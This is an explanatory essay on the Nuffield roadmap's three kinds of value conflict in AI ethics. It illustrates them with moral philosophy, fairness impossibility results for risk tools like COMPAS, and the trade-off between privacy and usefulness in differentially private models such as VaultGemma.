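# Telling true ethical dilemmas from practical and false ones in AI ethics

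## The Nuffield roadmap and its three kinds of value conflict

Much of AI ethics concerns conflicts between values. A hospital that shares patient records with a software company may get better diagnoses but lose some of its patients' privacy. A court that adopts a more accurate tool for predicting reoffending may treat one group of defendants worse than another. In some conflicts, no technology would let people have more of one value without less of the other. In others, the obstacle is only the present state of technology, or a shortage of time or money, and further work could remove it. Sometimes the supposed choice is a mistake, because an option that serves both values is already available. People who wrongly believe that a conflict is unavoidable will give up something they could have kept, while those who wrongly expect research to remove it may wait for a solution that never comes.

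In *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) named these cases true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas, and urged researchers to identify which kind each conflict in AI ethics is.

### Origin and method

Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave wrote the report at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on social policy, paid for it. In 2018 the foundation had committed £5 million over five years to a new body, the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The foundation wanted the report to inform the institute's programme of work, so the report is subtitled "a roadmap for research" and is intended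 mainly for people who plan, fund or carry out research and policy work.

The five authors reviewed more than 100 academic papers in English, from computer science, law, philosophy and other fields, along with policy documents and some widely cited news articles. They also held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts, and a series of smaller discussions. They considered only problems that had emerged or were emerging at the time, and left out solutions that would require radical political or technological change. Such a review can show which conflicts people in the field were discussing, but not how common each one is. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that much of the debate rests on journalists' case studies and hypothetical scenarios, which may not be representative.

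### From principles to tensions

In 2017 and 2018, companies, governments and professional bodies published many lists of ethical principles for AI. Four of the roadmap's five authors (all but Dihal) examined these lists in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a paper for a January 2019 conference. They found that the lists overlapped heavily in saying that AI should serve the common good, should not harm people or undermine their rights, and should respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. They saw some use in a short list, which gives people from different fields something to agree on and can become the basis for standards and regulation. But a principle broad enough for everyone to sign commits nobody to very much, and two principles on the same list can require opposite things of the same system. When the roadmap came out, Cave said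 more bluntly in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'* that such principles were to a significant degree "just postponing" ethical debate.

The conference paper gives an example from *AI in the UK*, an April 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that some programs could already diagnose a disease more accurately than doctors, though nobody could fully explain their decisions. They add that such programs could save lives, and that in some situations every user might agree that one is worth using without a complete explanation. The rule would forbid the program even then. Benefiting patients conflicts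 here with explaining decisions to them, and the rule puts explanation first without mentioning what patients might lose.

This criticism is fair to the sentence but somewhat hard on the committee. Its members had heard witnesses describe the trade-off between methods that are easy to understand and methods that can be more accurate. Elsewhere in their report, they accepted that regulators of safety-critical systems should be able to insist on transparent methods, even at some loss of accuracy. They also thought the problem might be temporary. Where deep neural networks (layered models that learn from large amounts of data) could not yet explain their decisions, they wrote, this might mean delaying some uses "until alternative solutions are found". Their rule still gives no way to weigh what is lost by waiting, and the UK Government made roughly that point in its *Government response to House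 of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). It replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI, that transparency could be prohibitively difficult for deep learning, and that the benefits of AI also had to be weighed.

Telling people to avoid conflicts between principles does not help much either. The Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI (2018) required readers to interpret its principles consistently, so that no conflict could stop anyone from applying them. Whittlestone and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to do that. They proposed starting with the conflicts, by looking at concrete uses of a technology, finding the values that conflict there, and then asking whether people can have both.

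### Values and tensions

The roadmap defines "values" as deeply held and fairly widely shared commitments: goals and ideals that people endorse on reflection, defend to one another, and use to shape how they organise their common life. This excludes mere desires and pleasures, as well as what economists call revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people buy or choose. Someone who clicks "accept" on every website's request to track them has shown a preference for getting on with the page, but may still think, on reflection, that privacy is important.

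The roadmap also assumes that several values are at stake in AI, not one overall goal such as utility or human flourishing. A person can therefore know all the consequences of two options and still not know which to choose, whereas a single goal would reduce every conflict to working out which option produces more of it.

In the roadmap, a "tension" is any conflict between values, however deep or shallow. Whittlestone and colleagues stress that they mean a conflict between pursuing two values in a particular application of technology, not between the values in the abstract. Efficiency and privacy, for instance, conflict only in particular uses of data. A hospital can shorten its queues by rearranging appointments without affecting anyone's privacy. But in one of the roadmap's hypothetical cases, a public hospital short of money gives a private company access to scans, medical histories and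 records of patients' behaviour in exchange for an algorithm that greatly improves diagnosis. The algorithm works only if the data are plentiful and easy to transfer, which makes it hard to predict how the company will use them, and so hard to guarantee privacy or obtain meaningful consent.

The Nuffield roadmap identifies four central tensions: more accurate decisions and predictions versus fair and equal treatment; personalised services versus solidarity and citizenship; better and more efficient services versus privacy and people's control over their own information; and the convenience of automation versus self-actualisation and dignity. It does not present this list as complete. It suggests finding other tensions by looking for technologies whose benefits and harms fall on different groups, that bring short-term benefits but long-term harms, or that benefit individuals but harm society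 as a whole. An example of the last kind is a health algorithm that advises individual users against vaccination.

### The three kinds

In a true dilemma, an agent would ordinarily have reason to pursue each of two or more values, duties or obligations, but cannot pursue them all because the acts that further one undermine another. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of Antigone in the Greek tragedy, who has a duty to bury her brother and a duty to obey the king, who forbids it. They say the conflict lies in the nature of the values, so no "clever practical solutions" can avoid it. They think some uses of AI may pose true dilemmas, for instance where people cannot introduce a new automating technology without devaluing certain human skills.

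In a dilemma in practice, the tension comes from current technology and constraints, including the time and resources available for finding a solution. The roadmap gives the example of transparency and accuracy. The most accurate models tend to be complex and therefore hard for people to understand, but the two ideals do not inherently conflict.

In a false dilemma, people seem to have to choose between two important values but have other options. The roadmap's example is a company that claims it must sacrifice privacy without having properly studied whether it could reach its goals some other way. The roadmap describes two ways people make this mistake. They may fail to see that existing technology can resolve the tension, or they may wrongly assume that they have to introduce a technology immediately. The overlooked option can therefore be using a better technical method, spending more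 time and money to find one, or waiting.

The conference paper by Whittlestone and colleagues used slightly different wording. It defined a tension as any conflict between important values or goals, "whether apparent, contingent or fundamental", in which it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. "Apparent" corresponds to the later false dilemma, "contingent" to the dilemma in practice and "fundamental" to the true dilemma. The rest of the paper, though, used only two kinds: strict trade-offs, where nobody can get more of one value without sacrificing another, and practical tensions, which come from current technological or social constraints. It did not treat merely apparent conflicts separately. The roadmap's executive summary keeps a trace of this two-way division, contrasting fundamental conflicts with tensions that are "either illusory or permit practical solutions". The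 meaning of "trade-off" also changed. A strict trade-off in the conference paper is a kind of conflict, whereas a trade-off in the roadmap is a choice to accept less of one value to get more of another. People may have to make that choice in a dilemma in practice as well as in a true dilemma.

### What each kind calls for

In a true dilemma, someone has to decide which value comes first, or how much of one to give up. Whittlestone and colleagues list some judgements that would be needed if practical means could not remove their four tensions. These include how much risk to privacy is acceptable for the sake of better disease screening, and when a public body may use an algorithm that is more accurate on average but performs worse for a particular subgroup.

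Governments and businesses usually answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis. Analysts convert all the costs and benefits of a policy into a single unit, such as money or a measure of well-being, and recommend the policy if the benefits are larger. The procedure is clear and looks objective. The Nuffield roadmap accepts it as one input to a decision but cautions against relying on it alone, because it is technocratic and ignores the fact that values are vague and hard to quantify. The numbers can also hide controversial value judgements. For example, an analyst who puts a price on a breach of medical privacy has already settled much of the question. Putting an economic value on something can also change people's attitude to it, and the roadmap gives this as the reason the method causes so much controversy when analysts apply it to the environment and other complex public goods. The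 roadmap does not work through an AI case in which cost-benefit analysis goes wrong, so its argument rests on general features of the method and on experience in other fields.

The roadmap recommends public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with the help of experts and moderators. Deliberation should give a voice to everyone with a stake in the outcome and reach decisions that, even if imperfect, people can defend in public. It should also identify trade-offs that are compatible with the rights of the people affected, so participants may not vote those rights away. The roadmap describes several ways of finding out what people think, from surveys and interviews to discussions of future scenarios. It presents citizen forums, where members of the public and experts meet repeatedly to draft recommendations for policymakers, as particularly suitable for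 trade-offs.

The Nuffield roadmap makes a modest claim for deliberation. It cites evidence that groups given the chance to reflect on what they care about can reduce conflict and reach compromises. But it adds that citizens will rarely all share the same values, that any consultation captures opinion only at one moment, and that understanding public values is only one part of a larger political process. Deliberation is supposed to make a trade-off legitimate, but the trade-off still involves a loss.

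For a dilemma in practice, the choice is between deploying the technology now, which requires the same kind of trade-off as a true dilemma, and delaying deployment while investing in research that might serve both values. The roadmap also allows for a mixture of the two. It doesn't separately discuss remedies for false dilemmas, but the definition implies that the remedy is to find the option the parties have overlooked.

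A single case may need more than one of these responses. Whittlestone and colleagues note in a footnote that a concrete case may well combine all three kinds of conflict, once we distinguish more finely between the values of the different people involved. The hospital that trades patient data for a diagnostic algorithm could be such a case. Perhaps the company has asked for more data than it needs, and the hospital could refuse part of the request without making diagnosis worse. Perhaps the remaining data are necessary, but nobody has yet found a good enough way to protect them. And a patient who objects to any commercial use of medical records would lose something however well the company protected the data.

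### The questions left to researchers

The roadmap therefore asks researchers to establish how far each important tension involves true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice or false dilemmas. It suggests that this will require close study of specific instances, with an eye to solutions that sacrifice neither value. Part of the work is conceptual, because researchers must say which kind of fairness they mean before they can find out whether an algorithm can be both accurate and fair. But the roadmap treats the questions as largely empirical, since they concern what is possible, and asks for evidence on what current technology can do and how it may develop. It proposes surveys of a wide range of technical experts, because a single researcher's opinion of the state of the art may not be typical. It also calls for more comparisons between algorithms and the human decision-makers they would replace.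 If the humans turn out to be both less accurate and more biased, accuracy and fair treatment may not conflict in that setting.

The roadmap lists such questions for each of the four central tensions. One is how far analysts can already draw useful conclusions from pooled personal data without exposing any individual's records. Another is whether there is any limit in principle to how finely companies can personalise a service. The answers would bear on which kind of conflict is present, but Whittlestone and colleagues give no test for using them to classify it. If ten years of research had failed to reconcile two values in some application, readers could not use the roadmap to determine whether the conflict was a true dilemma or researchers had not yet found the right method.

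## True dilemmas

Philosophers argued about moral dilemmas long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and they too use Antigone as an example. Their definition is similar to the roadmap's, but it differs in two ways that affect which conflicts in AI count as true dilemmas.

### What philosophers mean by a moral dilemma

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the usual formulation of moral conflict in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, in which someone ought to do *a* and ought to do *b* but cannot do both. One of his cases comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. King Agamemnon ought to lead his fleet to Troy and ought not to kill his daughter, but a goddess is holding back the wind until he sacrifices her.

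The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds two conditions. The person must be able to do each act separately, and neither requirement may override the other. It illustrates the second condition with an example from Plato, in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. The borrower ought to return the weapon, and he ought to protect people from harm. Protecting people is clearly more important, and he can return the weapon later, so this conflict is not a genuine dilemma.

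Kant, Mill and many others assumed that a sound moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. One argument for their view combines the principle that "ought" implies "can" with agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Together these imply that a person in a dilemma can do both things, but a dilemma is a case in which the person can't. Williams gave up agglomeration, while other philosophers who accept dilemmas gave up "ought implies can". Opponents keep both principles and deny that dilemmas exist. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Philosophers who accept dilemmas think she fails one child whatever she does. Opponents reply that her duty is to save one child or the other, and that she fulfils it by choosing.

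The roadmap does not need to settle this dispute, because its definition of a true dilemma requires only unavoidable loss, and people can lose something without anyone doing wrong. The encyclopedia describes an army medic who can save a soldier's life only by amputating his leg without enough anaesthetic. The medic will regret the pain but has no reason to feel guilty. Similarly, a very good translation program might leave fewer people with a reason to learn languages. That would be a loss even if adopting the program wronged nobody.

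Wrongdoing can also be unavoidable when the choice is easy. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) gives the example of Eteocles, who in another play by Aeschylus must fight his brother or let his brother's army destroy the city. She thinks the destruction of the city is clearly worse, but that killing a brother is still a horrible wrong. She therefore distinguishes a tragic dilemma, where every option involves wrongdoing, from a case where nobody can rank the options. Under the encyclopedia's stricter definition, Eteocles faces no genuine dilemma if his duty to save the city overrides his duty to his brother.

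Both unavoidable loss and unavoidable wrongdoing differ from not knowing which duty is stronger. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Some philosophers think the student was unsure only because he could not tell how much difference he would make to the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one obligation may prevail even when someone cannot tell which. A hospital board may likewise agonise over privacy and diagnosis for months without facing a dilemma in the philosophers' sense.

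The roadmap's definition is looser than the philosophers' because it does not require wrongdoing, but it is stricter about where the conflict comes from. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. These duties would not clash if clients always told the truth, but the lawyer cannot make that happen. Many philosophers would accept that such a conflict can be a dilemma, since the lawyer cannot fulfil both duties. It does not meet the roadmap's definition, because the conflict comes from how clients behave and not from the nature of the values.

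### Antigone and the decree

Antigone's case may not meet the roadmap's stricter standard either. Her brother Polynices died attacking Thebes, and King Creon, her uncle, has ordered the citizens to leave the body unburied. Her duties to her brother and to the king conflict only because of that order, which Creon could revoke. He does give way in the end, but too late to save her. Cowley, in *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies*, contrasts her situation with that of Agamemnon, who is one man with two terrible options. The conflict in *Antigone* is between two people, and Creon has plenty of room to relent before he carries out his threat.

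Creon and Antigone feel little conflict because Creon cares only about the city and Antigone only about her duty to the family's dead. In a chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness* on Sophocles' *Antigone*, Nussbaum (2001) discusses this kind of simplification as a strategy, because people who commit to fewer things face fewer conflicting demands. But a value someone has stopped caring about may still be at stake. Creon learns this when his son dies, and he admits that he has reasoned badly.

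Nussbaum argues more broadly that people should look for ways to prevent such conflicts. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. People can use cost-benefit analysis to help with the obvious question, but not to raise or answer the tragic one, and it often hides the fact that a situation is tragic. Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth asking even when the answer is no, because it leads people to think about how to design a society where fewer people face such choices. In Bill Moyers's interview *Martha Nussbaum*, she applies the same idea to Creon, who thinks of the city as if it did not consist of families. Only people who see the conflict honestly can ask how their institutions might make it less likely.

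Nussbaum's best practical example comes from India, where poor parents often kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages to survive. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than the lost wages. According to Nussbaum, the programme almost eliminated illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. The state government could provide both schooling and food, while an economist advising the parents would have asked how to trade one against the other.

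There are two ways to defend the roadmap. The first is that Antigone cannot repeal the decree, so for her the conflict is as unavoidable as any other. This is true, but it makes the dilemma depend on her position rather than on the values themselves. A poor parent in India was in the same position before the school meals were introduced.

The second reply is better. If the value that conflicts with burial is the city's refusal to honour those who attack it, repealing the decree would give up one value for the other, because Creon wants Polynices to lie unburied. If the value is only respect for the law, repeal lets Antigone bury her brother and still obey the law. If the city mainly wants to mark the disgrace of treason, it has other ways to do so. Athens, for example, refused traitors burial in its own soil but generally let their families bury them elsewhere. So whether the story is a true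 dilemma or an avoidable one depends on how someone describes the values.

Calling a conflict unavoidable always means holding something fixed, whether that is who is choosing, what the law says, how much money there is, or precisely what each value demands. Whether a conflict is avoidable also depends on how much of each value people insist on. Nussbaum notes that a society could set its minimum standards so high that tragic conflicts would be everywhere and no ingenuity could resolve them, or so low that they would be easy to meet but would not give people a decent life.

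### Conflicting measures of fairness

The roadmap's clearest candidate for a true dilemma in AI concerns fairness. Whittlestone and colleagues say that some definitions of it are fundamentally in conflict. The debate began with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, and mathematicians soon showed that in most circumstances a tool that meets one of these standards of fairness must fail the other.

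Suppose a court uses a tool to flag likely reoffenders in two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Precision (share of flagged people who reoffend) | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

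The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gave the formula behind this result. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, then:

**false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders caught**

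The formula follows from counting. The number of reoffenders caught is the size of the group times *p* times the share caught. Precision determines how many false flags there are for each correct one, so at 80% precision there is one false flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. If precision and the share caught are the same in both groups, the false positive rates differ only when the base rates differ, and they always differ then unless the tool makes no false flags or catches nobody.

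Adjusting the tool doesn't help. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the tool would have to flag 16 people by mistake. If it still caught 16 reoffenders, its precision would fall to 50%. To keep precision at 80%, it would have to catch 64 reoffenders in a group that has only 20. Lowering group A's rate to 5% at the same precision would mean catching only 10 of its 50 reoffenders.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), proves a similar result for tools that give scores instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions: a score means the same probability in each group (calibration), reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders also have the same average score in each group. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts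 perfectly.

People are hard to predict and groups often differ in their base rates, so redesigning an imperfect tool will not remove the conflict between fairness measures. But the two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates, depend on facts about the world that could change. The proofs also do not show that fairness requires each measure, or that it requires an exact match between groups.

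### Three replies

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin with its true chance of landing heads printed on it. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm seems perfectly fair, since it treats everyone the same way and uses the best possible information. He then divides the people between two rooms. If, for example, one room has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins, and the other has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins, then on average ten people in each room will get heads. Yet among those who get tails, the algorithm will wrongly predict heads for three out of ten in the first room and four out of ten in the second. The precision of its heads predictions also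 differs, at 75% and 60%. Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm can violate nearly all the usual measures, and that only calibration remains a possible requirement.

If Hedden is right, a court can use a calibrated tool without giving up any fairness, and the conflict is closest to a false dilemma. Separate work gives some reason to doubt that the measures capture what people mean by fairness. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) describes them as imperfect stand-ins for a human value. It cites research in which people outside the field disagreed with some of the measures. One measure requires a tool to select equal shares of each group, and the people who understood it better liked it less.

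Courts, however, have nothing like the labels on Hedden's coins. In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues object that real tools judge a person from data about other, similar people, and that this may call for protections that the coin case does not. A defendant in group A might reasonably complain about bearing more of the tool's mistakes because of what others in the group have done. Hedden's example shows that fairness does not always require equal error rates, but it is weaker evidence about a court whose data reflect a history of unequal treatment. Even if the unequal error rates are not unfair, the people flagged by mistake still suffer an unavoidable loss, which is enough for a true dilemma under the roadmap.

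Ben Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the usual framing of the problem. He argues that the conflict looks inescapable because analysts consider a single decision and take everything around it for granted. Green proposes that governments reduce the social disadvantages that make the base rates unequal, and that they change what follows from the prediction. Unequal false positive rates do much less harm when a flag leads to an offer of housing or treatment than when it leads to jail.

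This reply makes the conflict something like a dilemma in practice, although the obstacle is social injustice rather than a lack of technology. Its weakness is that making a city less unequal takes time, and the measures still conflict for a judge with a defendant in court this afternoon. Changing the consequences of a flag is quicker, but it needs lawmakers to act, much as Antigone needed Creon to.

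Andrew Bell, Lucius Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, question whether the measures have to match exactly. They show mathematically that if people tolerate small differences between groups, many models can satisfy several supposedly incompatible measures at once, and they find such models in experiments on five real datasets. The formula shows why. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, a tool with 80% precision that caught 80% of reoffenders would have a false positive rate of 16.4% in group B and 20% in group A. Many people would accept a gap of less than four percentage points.

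Where suitable models are already available, this makes the conflict a false dilemma. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap is fifteen points, which is more than a small tolerance allows. Better prediction would narrow the gap, so the conflict may then be a dilemma in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, showing that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. Bell and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because tolerances of a few points can still allow clearly unequal base rates and imperfect predictions. Someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and the people who bear the extra mistakes may want a smaller one than the court does.

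### Accuracy against fairness

The impossibility results show that measures of fairness conflict with one another when prediction is imperfect. They do not prove that accurate tools must be unfair, as people sometimes claim, and greater accuracy is one way to avoid this conflict. There is still reason to expect fairness requirements to reduce accuracy somewhat. If designers first choose the most accurate tool they can build from their data and then add a fairness requirement, the requirement may rule that tool out and cannot make a more accurate one available. How much accuracy they lose is an empirical question.

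In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) found that models could be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places: mental health care for people leaving jail, housing inspections, support for students at risk of dropping out, and crowdfunding for schools. They measured accuracy as precision, the proportion of selected cases that were in need, and fairness as whether the model found the same share of those in need in each group. After training the models, they set a separate cut-off score for each group to even out those shares, while keeping the total number selected the same. The disparities fell substantially, and precision hardly changed.

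This is plausible because the adjustment mostly swaps people near the cut-off. If a programme with 500 places drops 40 people who each have a 55% chance of needing help and admits 40 who each have a 50% chance, it will reach only two fewer people in need on average. In settings like these, the choice between accuracy and this kind of fairness is a false dilemma, because a simple existing method delivers both.

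Other settings are less favourable. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare rules for detaining 30% of them before trial. They estimated that requiring equal false positive rates for black and white defendants would increase violent crime by 7%, compared with the rule that best protected public safety. A court that adopted the requirement would have to detain some low-risk defendants and release some high-risk ones. This finding is compatible with the earlier one because the two studies examined different decisions and asked for different kinds of equality. Sacrificing accuracy also doesn't always help the people it is supposed to protect. Datta and colleagues report that, for each measure in a family of fairness measures based on cause and effect, some other model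 is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group.

Even the 7% depends on which events are recorded as crimes. Courts usually have data on arrests and convictions, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. A tool that predicts arrests less accurately might then predict actual offending better, and some of the apparent downside of fairness would be due to errors in the data.

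## Dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas

Kerala's school meals ended a conflict by giving poor families a new option. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel explain in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* how new technology can do the same.

### How a new option removes a conflict

They take the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran. A person has to choose one option from an opportunity set, which contains everything that physical and practical constraints allow. Each of the person's values has a threshold, the least amount of that value an acceptable option must deliver. The acceptable options are those that meet every threshold:

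**option *x* is acceptable if *v*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every value *i***

Here *v*ᵢ(*x*) is how much of value *i* option *x* delivers, and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that value. If at least one option meets every threshold, the choice may be hard, but the person can live by all their values. If no option does, the person is morally overloaded, and any choice will fall short on at least one value.

Van den Hoven and colleagues give the example of a parent whose new neighbours have invited them to a house-warming party. The parent feels obliged to go but also has to look after a baby, and no babysitter is free. In ancient Greece the parent would have had to fail one obligation. With a baby monitor, the parent can go next door and still hear the baby. The values and thresholds are the same as before, but the opportunity set now contains an option that meets both. (It might not if the party were across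 town, since looking after a baby includes being able to reach it quickly.)

Most of Kuran's own remedies don't change the available options. People can make up for falling short on a value by doing more for it next time, avoid situations where their values clash, or revise the values themselves. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that revising a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it less demanding. Van den Hoven and colleagues think Kuran overlooked innovation, which doesn't have this drawback.

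Van den Hoven and colleagues also think people have a duty to look for such innovations. In 1980 the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that we should act so that, whenever we ought to do each of two things, we can do both. Even the best choice in a dilemma leaves a duty unfulfilled, and the regret this causes is a reason to prevent the next dilemma. Marcus's principle is an aim, so people do not necessarily do wrong when they fail to achieve it. Van den Hoven and colleagues apply it to engineers, who can often change what other people are able to do. But engineers cannot make a logical contradiction possible, so no invention will satisfy fairness measures that are mathematically incompatible in the case at hand.

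### Using personal data while protecting privacy

Computer scientists have measured how far innovation can reconcile the use of personal data with privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a simple attack on a medical database. An attacker who knows that Mr X is in the database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have the trait. Both answers are statistics about a large group, but the difference between them reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

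Differential privacy is a standard for preventing this. It requires any result to be almost as likely without a given person's record as with it, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets how close "almost" has to be. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which in the case of one added record amounts to:

**chance of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ**

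The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which can be zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding Mr X's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate answers.

The standard method for a simple count is to add a random error whose average size is 1/ε, or ten people here. If 8,000 patients have the trait, an error of ten hardly matters to a medical researcher, but it hides the difference that one patient makes. For a question like this, a hospital can have both useful statistics and strong privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards can make it hard to adopt.

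Language models are a harder case, because they can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, Google limited how much any one piece of text could influence the change, then added random noise. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Leaving δ aside, one sequence can therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. Google also gave the model 50-token openings from about a million samples of its training text to test whether it would reproduce what came next. Google found no memorisation, whereas every earlier non-private Gemma model had shown some.

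The guarantee protects sequences rather than people, so someone whose address appears on a hundred web pages gets much less protection than someone whose address appears once. Google's training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies, the limit on ε rises to 14, which allows a factor of more than a million and so guarantees almost nothing.

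VaultGemma also performs worse than Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. The report compares both with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

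Google concluded that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Not all of the gap is due to privacy, since Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained an older model, GPT-J, on the same new Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, then had each version write articles on those topics. On AI topics, 37.7% of the factual claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The differences on science topics were smaller but in the same direction.

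Ramesh and colleagues expected private training to make a model worse at recalling rare facts, but found that it also made the model state falsehoods more often. They think this happens because the noise added during training spreads probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which could not have been trained on the articles because they were written after its release. A hospital that chose a private model to protect its patients might therefore get more false statements in their discharge summaries.

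VaultGemma was still the privately pre-trained model that Ramesh and colleagues tested in September 2026. Google's follow-up talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), is about fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data. Private fine-tuning helps a company with confidential records, but it protects only those records. The VaultGemma report had warned that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information from its original training data.

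The gap could narrow. Google's method protects against an attacker who has the whole model, but *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that many users see only a model's outputs. Protecting against a weaker attacker might reduce performance less, though it would not be enough for VaultGemma, which anyone can download. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also proved that for one idealised task, identifying which language a sample comes from, errors can fall essentially as fast with differential privacy as without it. That task is very different from building a chatbot, but the result shows that privacy does not always make learning worse.

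### The part that no method can remove

Some of the conflict between privacy and usefulness will remain. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's *VaultGemma* announcement that the model in effect does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence. This protects private details, but it also excludes useful facts that only one document contains.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a more general limit. Suppose a database records whether each of 10,000 people has some condition, and its owner will say how many people in any chosen group have it, with an error of at most 100. An attacker who has the answers for every possible group can work out the correct status of at least 9,600 people.

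The attacker looks for any list of 10,000 yeses and noes that fits every published answer to within 100. Suppose the list marks "no" for some people who have the condition. The true count for this group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. The published answer is within 100 of both, so the group has at most 200 people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 200 people "yes". The list therefore has at most 400 mistakes, four times the largest error in the answers.

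Dwork and Roth note that attackers don't need to ask about every possible group, which would be infeasible. They can recover almost everything with far fewer questions, roughly in proportion to the number of people, unless the answers are inaccurate enough. Dwork and Roth stress that this limit applies to every method of protecting privacy, including those not yet invented.

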